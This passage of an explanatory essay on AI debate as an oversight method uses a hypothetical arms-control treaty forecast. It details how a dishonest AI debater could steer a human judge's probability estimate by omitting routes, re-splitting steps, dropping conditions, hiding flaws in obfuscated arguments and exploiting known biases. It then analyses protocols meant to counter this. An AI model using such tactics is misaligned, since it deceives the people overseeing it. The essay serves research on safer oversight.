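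Lanir and Kahneman went back to the results some thirty years later and concluded that the conditional probabilities were "profoundly flawed." The respondents had said that a failure of the talks would make all-out war more likely but would not affect the chance of a change of regime in Jordan or Saudi Arabia, although they would surely have agreed that a war would endanger those governments. Lanir and Kahneman argue that the respondents had answered an easier question, whether failed talks would directly cause a regime to fall. The exercise was small, and the diagnosis rests on the pattern of the answers, since nobody scored them against events. But the questions were much like those in the treaty example, and the respondents had more help than most judges get.

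The same mistake would distort the seventh step of the treaty forecast. If a site escapes the inspectors, that is evidence that B is good at hiding things, so the site is more likely to escape A's intelligence services too, even though the first escape doesn't cause the second. A judge who looks only for a direct cause won't raise the probability of the seventh step, and a debater who wants a low total has no reason to point out the mistake.

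Lanir and Kahneman's readers also gave little weight to the numbers. When told that a failure of the talks would raise the probability of war with Syria by 10 points, the ministry's director-general called that a small difference. The minister found the probabilities "interesting" and said the report had helped because a few of its judgments and arguments were surprising. An official who considers 10 points small is unlikely to object to a five-point difference in one of eight steps.

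### Choosing the steps

A debater can also change the total through its choice of decomposition, without giving a false probability for any step.

The simplest way is to leave out other routes to the same outcome. The adviser's chain, which gives 27%, covers only a secret data centre. B might also steal A's unreleased models, rent computing power in a third country under another name, or make a breakthrough on its declared machines and keep it secret. If each of these three has a 10% chance and all four routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.73 × 0.9³, or about 47%. A debater who wants the leaders to sign can present the 27% as the whole risk.

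When an argument omits a route to the outcome, the honest debater has to attack the rule that connects the steps to the conclusion, because none of the subclaims covers that route. It then has to support its objection with an estimate of the missing route, which is likely to be another chain of uncertain steps with the same weaknesses as the first.

Merging or splitting steps should not change the total probability, but it does if people give similar figures to steps of different sizes. Suppose the debater merges steps five to seven into one, "the programme stays hidden", and the judge accepts 0.85 for that too. The chain now has six steps, and its total rises to 38%. If the debater instead splits each of the original eight steps in two and the judge accepts 0.85 for every part, the total falls to 7%. To correct for this, the judge would have to notice that smaller steps need higher probabilities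 and work out how much higher.

The third method is to drop a condition without mentioning it. A debater might support its figure for the seventh step with a record showing that A's intelligence services miss 60% of hidden sites. The record could be accurate, but the step concerns only sites that inspectors have already missed. If the correct figure for those sites is 0.85, using 0.60 lowers the total from 27% to 19%. An opponent who notices can explain the mistake in a sentence, but may have no data on the smaller group.

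### How detail affects people's estimates

These methods would matter less if judges could tell when a detailed forecast had been given too high or too low a probability, but experiments suggest that they often can't.

In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The combination can't be more probable than the suspension alone, because it includes the suspension. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the suspension alone. Similarly, forecasters put the probability of a 30% fall in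 American oil consumption at 0.22%, and of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%.

This is called the conjunction fallacy. The individual forecasters were arguably not inconsistent, since nobody saw both versions, and reading about Poland may have usefully suggested a way for relations to break down that the others had not thought of. That doesn't make their estimates any safer to use. A judge in a debate also hears the scenarios that the debaters choose to describe, and usually doesn't see how it would have answered without them.

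The same error appeared when people saw both versions together. Of 147 students with no training in statistics, 65% gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. Heuer attributes this to people roughly averaging the probabilities of the parts when they should multiply them. Three events with a 70% chance each have a joint probability of about 34%, but they feel like 70%. On this account, a debater can make the treaty scenario more convincing by adding a ninth step with a probability of 95%. This raises the average from 85% to 86% but lowers the joint probability from 27% to 26%.

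Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because an average can't exceed its highest part. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 48% of 96 Stanford students thought a runner was more likely to finish the second half of a mile in under 1:55 and the whole mile in under four minutes than to do either one. Tversky and Kahneman thought people were responding to the causal link between the two events. In another experiment, students ranked a possible murder as somewhat more likely when the description included the suspect's motive, which was to stop an employee from talking to the police. The treaty forecast opens with B's decision to cheat, and a dishonest debater could easily supply a motive for that decision.

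Simple changes to a question can remove much of the error. When students in the heart-attack experiment first estimated how many of the men were over 55, the share who made the mistake fell from 65% to 31%. It fell to 25% when the question asked about numbers of men out of 100, and to 11% with both changes. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that such biases can disappear when questions ask for frequencies. Collins's review of the dispute, *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, has some sympathy for his general approach but less for the attempt to dismiss the original findings. Since 11% of students still made the mistake with both changes, frequencies seem to help a great deal without solving the problem completely. In the treaty debate, a judge could picture 100 futures and ask how many are left after each step.

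An opponent's argument can help too. In a betting game with a die, 65% of the students who played for real money chose a sequence of rolls that was less likely than another option, because it was that other sequence with an extra roll at the front. When a separate group of 88 students saw the arguments for both choices, 76% picked the correct one. This is encouraging for debate, where the opponent's job is to point out such relations. But a similar argument worked much less well when the question was about a described person's job and political views, and geopolitical forecasts look more like that question than like the die game.

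Judges also pay too little attention to what a debater leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied diagrams of the reasons a car might not start. Experienced mechanics divided 100 imagined breakdowns between the seven main branches of a diagram, which included the battery, the fuel system and "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram with three of the branches missing. If the second group had assigned all the breakdowns from the missing branches to "all other problems", that category would have grown twice as much as it did. People who were not mechanics did even worse. A branch also seemed more important to people when it was split into two.

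The mechanics knew a great deal about cars and still overlooked half of what was missing. An official judging the treaty forecast has much less experience of secret AI programmes, so if a debater lists the routes to a hidden lead and ends with "other routes", the official will probably give that last item too little weight.

Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed a general explanation of these results in *Support Theory*. They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so a more detailed description can make the same event seem more likely. In one example, people gave a higher probability to a death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to a death from natural causes. Describing the alternatives in more detail makes the original event seem less likely. A debater who wants a high figure for B's cheating can therefore give a true list of the ways B might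 succeed, and one who wants a low figure can give a true list of the ways A might catch it.

The theory implies that the probabilities people give to an event and to its opposite should add up to 100%. In later experiments, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found some totals above 100% and others below (*The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*). Judges therefore can't correct for a debater's framing by subtracting a fixed amount from their estimates, because they would need to know whether the framing had raised or lowered them.

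### When splitting makes a likely event look unlikely

Splitting a forecast into many steps can also make the estimate too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The Arbital wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy* describes it as listing the stages an outcome must pass through, giving each a probability, and multiplying them into a small number. The objection is that this method can make almost any event look unlikely, including events that then happen.

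The standard example is Donald Trump's 2016 Republican presidential nomination. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, from the early free-for-all to a possible fight at the party convention. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each one, and six 50% chances multiply to 1/64, or about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. On Silver's figures, his chance of passing the other two was 25%, while his chance of winning the nomination was 75% on prediction markets.

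The gap in March is better evidence that 2% was wrong than Trump's win is, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. Arbital suggests that Silver imagined the later stages as they looked in August, when he should have asked how a candidate who had already won the first four would do. The conditional probabilities should have risen along the chain, as they do in the example of a well-organised State B. Even people who know the rule find it hard to apply, because an imagined victory changes their minds less than a real one does. The chain also omitted the route Trump took, which was to win enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight.

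Silver's estimate had already risen to 12% or 13% by early January, according to Fortune (2016). In an essay that May, quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), he wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. Reaching 12% requires a probability of about 0.70 at each stage where Silver had used 0.50. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Wang (2016) agreed with Silver's admission that there had been no real statistical model behind the early odds, which would mean that the stages made a guess look like a calculation. Wang added that the data had pointed towards Trump for a long time.

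Caution about extreme probabilities makes the error worse. Suppose an event depends on eight steps, each 99% likely, so that the event itself is 92% likely. A judge who has learned that people are often overconfident, and so never goes above 90%, rates each step at 90% and gets 43% for the event. Most people lean towards the middle in this way. Lanir and Kahneman noted that their respondents' probabilities were implausibly close to 50%.

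Extra detail can make a forecast look too likely or too unlikely, probably depending on how people judge it. People who read a scenario as a story and judge it as a whole tend to overrate its probability. Those who assign a probability to each step and multiply are more likely to end up too low, at least when they treat the steps as unconnected or stay close to 50%. A dishonest debater who wants A to reject the treaty could therefore tell the story of B's deception in detail and ask the judge for an overall impression. One who wants A to sign could ask for a cautious probability for each of the same eight steps and multiply them.

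### Whether breaking up a question helps forecasters

Yudkowsky concluded that people should not forecast this way at all. Many forecasters think that goes too far, because breaking questions up often seems to help. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* defends the practice after Yudkowsky criticised Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replies that a forecaster facing a large, uncertain question has little else to go on, and that thinking through the steps guards against the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting plans to go better than they do. Kaufman had not listed extra steps to get a low number. Kaufman wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the result had been high enough.

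The cryonics estimates also show that people using this method can disagree widely. Those who worked through the possible problems gave odds of success ranging from 1:4 to 1:435.

Experiments support breaking questions into parts. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon reported in 1975 that it improved people's judgments, as two earlier teams had found. In the heart-attack experiment, asking about one part of the question first halved the error rate. In 2013, Karvetski and colleagues found that people's probabilities became more accurate after a statistical adjustment that made them consistent with each other. Such an adjustment requires asking about the parts as well as the whole.

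The results for AI forecasters are less encouraging. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave four AI models from 2024 the same 100 questions with 38 different sets of instructions. They measured the effect of each on the Brier score, where lower is better:

| Instruction | Change in Brier score | Statistically significant |
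|---|---|---|
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 | no |
| Split the question by time | −0.008 | no |
| Split the event into parts | +0.007 | no |
| Make a Fermi estimate, built from rough guesses about the parts | +0.008 | no |
| Use Bayesian reasoning, revising a starting probability as evidence comes in | +0.030 | yes |

Asking the models to split the event also pushed their forecasts further from 50%, to an average distance of 16.7 points compared with 13.4 under the plain instruction. The forecasts were more decisive but no more accurate. The instruction to use Bayesian reasoning produced the most decisive forecasts, and they were clearly worse.

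These results apply only partly to the treaty question. The models tested are two years old and much weaker than current ones, which have much better forecasting records. Many of the questions were also about short-term changes, such as whether a French weather station would be warmer a week later, and these have few steps to separate. Still, the experiment suggests that telling a model to think in steps does not by itself improve its forecasts.

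Breaking up a question probably helps most when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. A forecaster may know little about secret AI programmes but quite a lot about how much electricity a data centre uses. Breaking up the question helps less when each part is as obscure as the original, as with B's tolerance for risk. The forecaster then has to make eight guesses instead of one and also get the connections between them right.

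Gains measured in neutral conditions may not carry over to a debate, where a dishonest debater would choose the steps that its opponent finds hardest to estimate. Kaufman had no stake in getting a low answer, and the forecasters in these experiments were not trying to beat an opponent.

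## The view that only short or robust arguments can be trusted

In the physics debates, debaters couldn't reliably find the flaw in a large argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge should trust an argument only if checking parts of it at random would probably reveal a flaw when its conclusion is wrong. An argument can meet this standard by being small enough that a few checks cover most of it, or robust enough that its conclusion is wrong only if many of its parts are.

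If a share f of an argument's parts is wrong and the judge checks m of them at random, the chance of finding at least one error is roughly 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ. In the obfuscated tree with one false claim among 1,024, a judge who makes 50 checks finds it about 5% of the time. Suppose instead that a conclusion rests on 1,024 pieces of evidence and is wrong only if at least a tenth of them are. If it is wrong, the judge will find an error in 50 checks more than 99% of the time. The two arguments are equally long, but the judge can test only the second by sampling.

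Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify any claim supported by an argument humans can understand, however long. They still thought it might verify arguments too large for a person to check unaided, as long as these were small compared with the computation used in training. This is presumably because training includes many debates. Over a million debates, random search would find a single flaw among 1,024 claims about a thousand times, which may be often enough to discourage debaters from hiding flaws this way. If the argument tree had ten more levels, random search would find the flaw about once.

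They believed that short or robust arguments can't justify many important decisions. This is an informed guess, since they did not try to count such decisions. Their reason was that people and AI systems know things both by reasoning step by step and by learning patterns from data, and debate mainly checks the step-by-step reasoning. They thought the way forward was either to find a class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate flaws, or to learn when to trust a system's judgement without an argument.

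### Why limited computing power matters

Halving an argument saves the judge a lot of work but doesn't reduce the honest debater's. Irving and colleagues note that the halving used to count primes also works for simulations without random events, so a simulation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps needs only 100 rounds. But the opponent has to know the simulation's true state at its midpoint to say which half contains the lie, and it may have to run 2⁹⁹ steps to find out. That would take about 20,000 years at a billion billion steps a second.

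The theorem that debate can solve any problem in PSPACE assumes an opponent who can find the flaw in a dishonest argument. Without such an opponent, Barnes and Christiano argued, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the honest debater could verify with its own computing resources. If the debaters have roughly the power of ordinary computers, the class of problems that debate can solve shrinks from PSPACE to MA.

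MA is named after Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, whom Arthur does not trust, gives him a written proof of moderate length, which Arthur checks with an ordinary computer and some coin tosses. A problem belongs to MA if some proof convinces Arthur more than two-thirds of the time when the answer is yes, and no proof convinces him more than a third of the time when the answer is no. Arthur can repeat the check to become more certain.

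Trusting only arguments short enough to check in full would exclude some questions that debate can settle, such as who wins from a given position in Go. Two perfect players can show who wins by playing one game, and a beginner can count the score. A written proof that Black wins would need a reply to every move White could make at every turn, which is too much for anyone to write down.

More capable AI systems are unlikely to remove this limit. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that probably no physical computer can solve the worst cases of such problems, however intelligent the system running on it. When an AI system seems to solve a very hard problem, such as predicting how proteins fold, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. This supports Barnes and Christiano's pessimism, because debaters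 find that kind of learned knowledge hardest to justify.

### Writing out the whole argument

An obfuscated argument works because the debate follows only one path through it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* notes that expanding the whole debate would expose the falsehood, if the debaters had enough computing power. In 2020, a reader had similarly suggested to Barnes and Christiano that each debater write a complete argument at the start, from which the opponent could quote. The reply was that this is close to how debate might run in practice, but works only for arguments short enough to write down.

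Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, developed this idea into a procedure with proofs. "Doubly efficient" means that neither the judge nor the honest debater needs much computation. The simplest version has three steps:

1. The first debater writes out every step of the argument.
2. The opponent names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, and the first debater wins if it is correct.

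The honest opponent can go through the whole text, so it doesn't have to guess which branch contains the flaw. Its work grows only slightly faster than the length of the argument, and the number of human judgements stays the same at any length. These guarantees hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

They depend on a person being able to judge every step, and on the debaters being able to predict that judgement. In the debate over RSA-2048, a list of ranges that supposedly contain no factor would not meet the first condition. The dishonest debater would have to write out a check of every possible factor, and would never finish.

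Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of an AI system that drafts a law or a contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. The procedure suits this task well because the opponent can read the whole text before pointing to a sentence. A forecast is different because most of the reasoning behind a figure such as 0.85 is usually not written down.

### When the steps are probabilities

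A second version of the procedure handles steps on which people disagree. For each step, the first debater states the probability that a randomly chosen person would say yes. The debaters then settle the step by a random draw that neither can control, and move on to the next. The opponent can stop at any step and object to the probability. The judge then asks many people about that step and compares their answers with the stated probability. If the opponent never objects, the result of the last step decides the debate.

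In one example, an AI system reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and must exclude those with clear flaws in their methods. The first debater says there is a 75% chance that a person would find such a flaw in a particular study. If the opponent objects, human raters examine the study, and the first debater wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%.

This version works efficiently only for robust arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require a number K such that, if no step's probability changes by more than some small amount, the conclusion's probability changes by less than K times that amount. They contrast the average answer in a poll, which barely changes if one person's answer is wrong, with whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, which a single error reverses. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the procedure saves effort only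 if K is well below the square root of the number of steps.

A chain of uncertain steps scores badly on this measure. Raising each of the treaty forecast's eight probabilities by one point adds about 3 points to the total of 27%. If the adviser splits each step into four equally likely parts, raising all thirty-two probabilities by one point adds about 11 points. Four times as many steps make the forecast about four times as sensitive, so the judge needs about sixteen times as many human judgements. For a long chain, checking every step would take less work.

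The fixed number of judgements is also large. Even with a K of 1, the constants in the published proof require roughly 20 million human answers about the disputed step. A tighter proof could presumably reduce this greatly, but for now the result shows how the required work grows without giving a practical number of judgements.

### What the treaty forecast would have to contain

To use doubly-efficient debate, the adviser would have to write out every source, calculation and inference behind its eight figures so that a person could judge each one. It could probably do this for some of the fifth step, on powering the site unnoticed, by listing the chips, the electricity they use and the nearby power stations. The first step, on whether B's leaders would cheat, is much harder because the adviser's figure may reflect patterns in thousands of speeches, memoirs and past crises, and no short list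 of reasons would reproduce it.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* discusses this difficulty. An AI system's reasoning can in principle be restated in steps that people can judge, but the restated version may be far too long to produce. If the adviser reasons in 1,000 steps, and each takes 1,000 steps to explain to a person, the full explanation has a million steps. Writing out the adviser's 1,000 steps and expanding only one, chosen by the opponent, would reduce the total to 2,000. But the adviser could then fill the original 1,000 steps with claims that neither debater can check, one of them false, and the opponent would again have to guess which one it is.

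Even a complete text would not show whether the forecast is accurate. In the version with probabilities, the right figure for a human judgement is the share of people who would say yes. If 85% of raters believe that B would cheat, a debater can defend 0.85 against every objection, whatever B later does. The procedure can show that a forecast agrees with what people would conclude after long reflection, but people who reflect on detailed scenarios make systematic mistakes. The judge's errors can also multiply in training. Lechner and colleagues show that in some learning problems, a few wrong verdicts lead to many times as many wrong answers.

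### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a debate a judge has to inspect. They define debate query complexity as the fewest bits the judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict. For every problem that debate can efficiently decide, this number grows only logarithmically with the question's size, so a million-bit question requires reading about 20 bits.

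The proof again has one debater write out a computation, but as a network of simple operations, each with at most two inputs. The opponent names one operation it says is wrong. Naming one of a million operations takes only twenty bits (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). The judge reads those bits and then three more, for the operation's two inputs and its result. When the answer depends on every bit of the question, no method lets the judge read many fewer bits, and letting the judge check at random doesn't help much either.

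This result is encouraging about the judge's time, but the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The paper lists debaters with limited computing power as an open problem. In the tree with 1,024 end claims, ten bits would be enough for the judge to locate the error exactly, but the honest debater doesn't know those bits. The theorem also concerns a precisely defined function that everyone in the debate knows, and A's leaders have no such function for determining whether B will gain a hidden lead.

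### The base rate as a quick test

The honest debater may still be able to win without finding the weak step. In the debate over RSA-2048, a quick test proves that the number has smaller factors without finding any of them. Similarly, a base rate can give the judge a reason to reject the overall forecast even if no one knows which step is wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 states have come under comparable inspections and that 5 of them gained a serious hidden lead within five years. Laplace's rule gives (5 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 27%. The dishonest debater claims 50%, but if that were the true rate, five or fewer cases in 20 would occur only about 2% of the time. The honest debater can present this argument in a minute, and it works equally well whether the dishonest debater has exaggerated one step or all eight.

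The count also meets Barnes and Christiano's standard. It is small enough for a judge to look up all 20 cases, and it is fairly robust, since reclassifying one case moves the estimate only to 23% or 32%.

The weak point is the choice of cases. The dishonest debater can say that only states with an advanced computer industry are comparable. If there were 8 of these, including all 5 that gained a lead, the same rule gives 60%. A debater who wants a low figure can point to the other 12, none of which gained a lead, and get 7%. All three calculations are correct. Forecasters call this the reference class problem. The debaters could argue about it at length, with each reason for including or excluding a case resting on further reasons, and a dishonest debater could hide a flaw in that argument too.

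Unlike the test for composite numbers, using 20 earlier states as a guide to B has not been proven to work. The record may also be incomplete, because a state that cheated without being caught would be counted as compliant. The base rate is therefore strong evidence against a forecast when the forecast is far too high under every reasonable choice of cases. Here the choices disagree, so the base rate is weak evidence.

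An AI adviser may have a better sense of the base rate than any list of 20 cases could give, but it would struggle to defend its estimate. On AXRP, Barnes gave the example of a rule of thumb that a model trusts because it worked throughout training. The model could in theory state how well the rule did on each half of the training data and invite its opponent to challenge either figure, but in practice neither debater would remember the individual cases. Barnes concluded that such problems make debate "significantly less powerful" than the researchers had hoped.

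### The cost of rejecting delicate arguments

A judge who trusts only short or robust arguments will also reject some true warnings. Suppose B is building a secret site, and A's adviser infers this from a shipment of cooling equipment, a power station with unaccounted-for output and the transfer of several engineers. Each clue could have an innocent explanation, and the inference fails if any one of them does. If the full case also depends on hundreds of small judgements about documents and satellite images, the judge can't distinguish it from an obfuscated argument.

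The argument's conclusion may still be true even if A's leaders reject the argument. They would go back to what they believed before, perhaps the base rate of 27%, and would sign if they accept any risk below one in three. Signing may be a serious mistake even if most such warnings are false. If ignoring a true warning is ten times as bad as acting on a false one, A should act on any warning with more than a one in eleven chance of being true.

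The standard also tends to favour reassurance. The warning that B will gain a hidden lead by this route is right only if all eight steps succeed, while the reassurance that B will fail is right if any one of them goes wrong. If the judge learns that one step is impossible, the risk from this route falls from 27% to zero, but learning that one step is certain raises it only to 32%. A single discovery can therefore refute the warning but only slightly weaken the reassurance, so a judge who prefers robust arguments will tend to believe the debater who says that B will fail.

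## The view that new rules can remove the advantage: prover-estimator debate

Accepting only short or robust arguments protects the judge but rejects some true warnings. Other researchers have tried to change the rules of debate so that obfuscation no longer gives an advantage. In ordinary recursive debate, the honest debater must say which subclaim is false, and an obfuscated argument wins because nobody can tell. In prover-estimator debate, one debater, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is, not which one is false. The prover must then show that one of those probabilities is wrong, and can't do this reliably if neither debater can find the flaw.

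Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in June 2025. Three other researchers then found and fixed an error in the main theorem, and joined them for the corrected version, published in July 2026. The correction changed the rewards, the definition of stability and the guarantees, but kept the basic idea.

The estimator's job resembles code review. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) describe a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, though neither the programmer nor the reviewer may know where they are. The reviewer can still estimate how likely each part is to work, and the programmer gains nothing without knowing which estimates are wrong.

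### The rounds and the rewards

In the corrected version, the prover first answers the question yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. Each round then has five steps:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's current figure for the claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims, using a rule for combining them that both sides accept.
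3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw that neither side controls picks one combination according to those probabilities, and the rule turns it into a yes or no for the claim.
5. The prover picks one subclaim to debate next, and the estimator's probability for it becomes the current figure.

In the last round, the judge decides the remaining claim directly. A copy of the prover with no record of the debate supplies the facts the judge needs. As in cross-examination, this stops the prover from adapting its facts to the dispute.

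The prover's reward in each round is

weight × call × (result − estimator's figure)

The call is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The result is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The random draw decides it in every round except the last, when the judge does. The estimator receives the negative of what the prover earns. For example, the estimator might first give a claim 30%, and the prover might call that too low. If the estimator's figures for the subclaims then imply 80%, the prover earns 0.5 times the weight on average. The estimator therefore loses only by contradicting itself until the last round, when it loses by being wrong.

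Later rounds count for more. The last round has a weight of 1, and each earlier round's weight is the next round's weight divided by ρ, a number that limits how sensitive the prover's argument may be. With ρ = 4 and three splits, the weights are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. The prover also gets a small reward at the start, 1/256 in this example, if a random draw from the estimator's first estimate matches the prover's answer. When both sides are honest, this is the prover's only reward, so the protocol works only if a dishonest prover can't get as much in the other rounds.

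### One false subclaim in eight

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not apply the protocol to geopolitical forecasts. The protocol needs subclaims that are true or false, and one way to get them from a forecast is to state minimum probabilities. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the treaty carries a risk of about 50% or more. It offers eight subclaims, each putting the probability of one step at 0.917 or more, given the earlier steps. Seven are true, but the other step has a probability of only 0.50, so the risk is about 27%. Neither side knows which subclaim is false.

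The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0%. After the split, its probabilities reflect exactly one false subclaim among the eight, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim on its own then has a probability of 7/8. When each probability is conditional on the earlier subclaims being true, the sequence is 7/8, 6/7, 5/6, 4/5, 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 0. The product is 0, which matches the estimator's figure for the main claim, so the prover earns nothing from that comparison.

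The prover now has to pick a subclaim. If it picks one at random and calls 7/8 too low, the judge finds the subclaim true seven times in eight and the prover gains 1/8. In the eighth case it loses 7/8. These average to zero:

7/8 × 1/8 − 1/8 × 7/8 = 0

Calling the 7/8 estimate too high also earns zero on average. In an ordinary debate, the honest side would have had to guess which subclaim was false and lost seven times in eight.

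The result changes if the prover secretly knows where the flaw is. It can then pick a subclaim it knows to be true and gain 1/8 every time, or pick the false one and gain 7/8. When a commenter on the 2025 post asked about this case, Irving replied that the protocol assumes two similar systems, with the estimator able to see the prover's thoughts or context. He added that a much stronger prover could make arguments the estimator can't defend against.

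In the other kind of bad forecast, every step is slightly exaggerated. If the right figure for each step is 0.85, all eight subclaims are false, so the estimator doesn't have to search for a false one. But the debate still ends with the judge deciding whether one step has a probability of at least 0.917. The theorems treat the judge's answer as the truth, so the prover wins with a bad forecast if the judge finds 0.917 reasonable for every step. Another commenter raised the general case of a judge with a consistent bias, and Irving agreed that such a bias could make the result unsafe even if the debaters played perfectly.

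### Probabilities that the prover cannot beat

In the example, the estimator could work out good probabilities from symmetry. Most arguments are less regular, and the estimator may not be able to solve any of the subclaims. The central idea of the proof is that the estimator only needs to give probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth.

A test here takes a question, the estimator's probabilities and a set of answers to the subclaims, and returns a number between −1 and 1. Each test has two averages over many questions, one using the true answers and the other using answers drawn at random from the estimator's probabilities. If the two averages differ by less than a small δ for every test the prover could run, the estimator's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth.

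This is stricter than calibration. A forecaster may be well calibrated overall but too optimistic about secret programmes and too pessimistic about open ones, and a prover that noticed this could choose subclaims to exploit those errors. An indistinguishable estimator has no pattern of error that the prover can detect. Because the tests include the prover's method of choosing a subclaim and saying whether the estimate is too high or too low, the prover can gain at most about 2δ per round on average.

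To prove that such an estimator exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues build it by repeated correction:

1. Start by giving every combination of answers the same probability.
2. Look for a test by which the prover could tell the estimates from the truth.
3. Shift the probabilities slightly in the direction that would reduce the difference, and adjust them so that they again add up to 1.
4. Repeat until no such test remains.

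This is a form of gradient descent, the method of small successive improvements that developers also use to train neural networks. A standard theorem limits the number of corrections, however hard the subclaims are. In the RSA-2048 debate, the estimator would only need to give the ranges probabilities that the prover could not improve on, which would never require factoring the number.

Nobody can run this procedure, because the second step requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but ordinary training would have to find it some other way. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, report the first attempt to train language models under the whole protocol.

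The estimator's size also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims. For q subclaims there are 2^q combinations of true and false, and the estimator needs a probability for each. The proof's limit on the estimator's size includes the factor q × 2^(3q), whereas the 2025 version had 2^(2q).

| Subclaims in one split | q × 2^(3q) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 128 |
| 4 | 16,384 |
| 8 | about 134 million |
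| 16 | about 4.5 million billion |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that q stays small. This rules out presenting a forecast as one flat list of thirty-two steps, but a prover could group the steps. For example, it could claim that the first sixteen steps have some minimum joint probability, and that the last sixteen do too if the first sixteen occur, then split each half again.

### The two guarantees

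Completeness protects an honest prover. Suppose that the prover knows the answer to the question and to every subclaim, and that its argument is stable enough for the chosen ρ. After d splits, its expected payoff is at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

This holds against any estimator, however much computing power it has.

The reason is easiest to see with one split. Suppose the right answer is yes and the estimator's first figure is too low by an amount e. The honest prover's starting payment is then worth (1 − e)/ρ² on average. The prover also calls the figure too low. To limit its loss, a dishonest estimator can choose figures for the subclaims that still make the main claim look doubtful. If its largest error on any subclaim is f, stability means that these figures can make the main claim look doubtful by at most ρ × f. The prover therefore earns at least (e − ρf)/ρ, or e/ρ − f. It then picks the subclaim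 with the largest error, and the judge's answer earns it f. The two f terms cancel:

(1 − e)/ρ² + e/ρ − f + f = (1 − e)/ρ² + e/ρ

Since ρ is at least 1 in the cases that matter here, this is never less than 1/ρ². The estimator loses in the next round whatever it gains by spreading its error over the subclaims. With more splits, the gain and loss cancel in the same way in every round.

Soundness limits what a dishonest prover can earn. For any prover, some estimator of limited size keeps the prover's average payoff at or below

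(share of questions answered correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that can be made smaller by giving the estimator more computation. The estimator's size grows with 1/η², so halving the margin makes it four times as large. This limit applies even if the prover's argument is unstable and nobody can answer the subclaims. If ρ = 4 and there are three splits, a prover who is always right and has stable arguments can earn at least 0.0039 on average. A prover who is right 70% of the time earns at most 0.0027 plus the margin, so the margin has to be well under 0.001 for the difference to matter.

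Because an honest prover's payoff has a known minimum, developers could use the prover's average payoff to check whether training has worked. If it stays too low, the prover is either giving wrong answers or failing to find stable arguments for right ones.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues combine the two guarantees into a theorem about where training ends up. If the prover settles on a strategy and the estimator then finds a nearly ideal response, the prover will do best by answering correctly on more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions, which is more than 95% for ε = 0.01. But the prover must know the answers and have a stable argument on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions. With the same ε, ρ = 4 and three splits, this allows about one exception in 25,600 questions. It is hard to imagine a set of geopolitical questions that comes close to meeting that condition.

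The estimator's winning strategy depends on the strategy the prover has chosen, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes training towards that kind of equilibrium as less stable and less tractable than training when honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Soundness also holds only on average over many questions, so a dishonest prover may win on some of them, and the treaty may be one. The guarantee would help A's leaders mainly by giving them a reason to trust how their adviser was trained, since it would not certify the verdict of a single debate.

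### Why chains are unstable

An argument is ρ-stable if small errors in the subclaims cause an error in the conclusion at most ρ times as large. More exactly, suppose the estimator's probability for each subclaim differs from the true answer by at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if those probabilities then give the wrong conclusion with a probability of at most ρ × ε, for every ε and however the errors are related.

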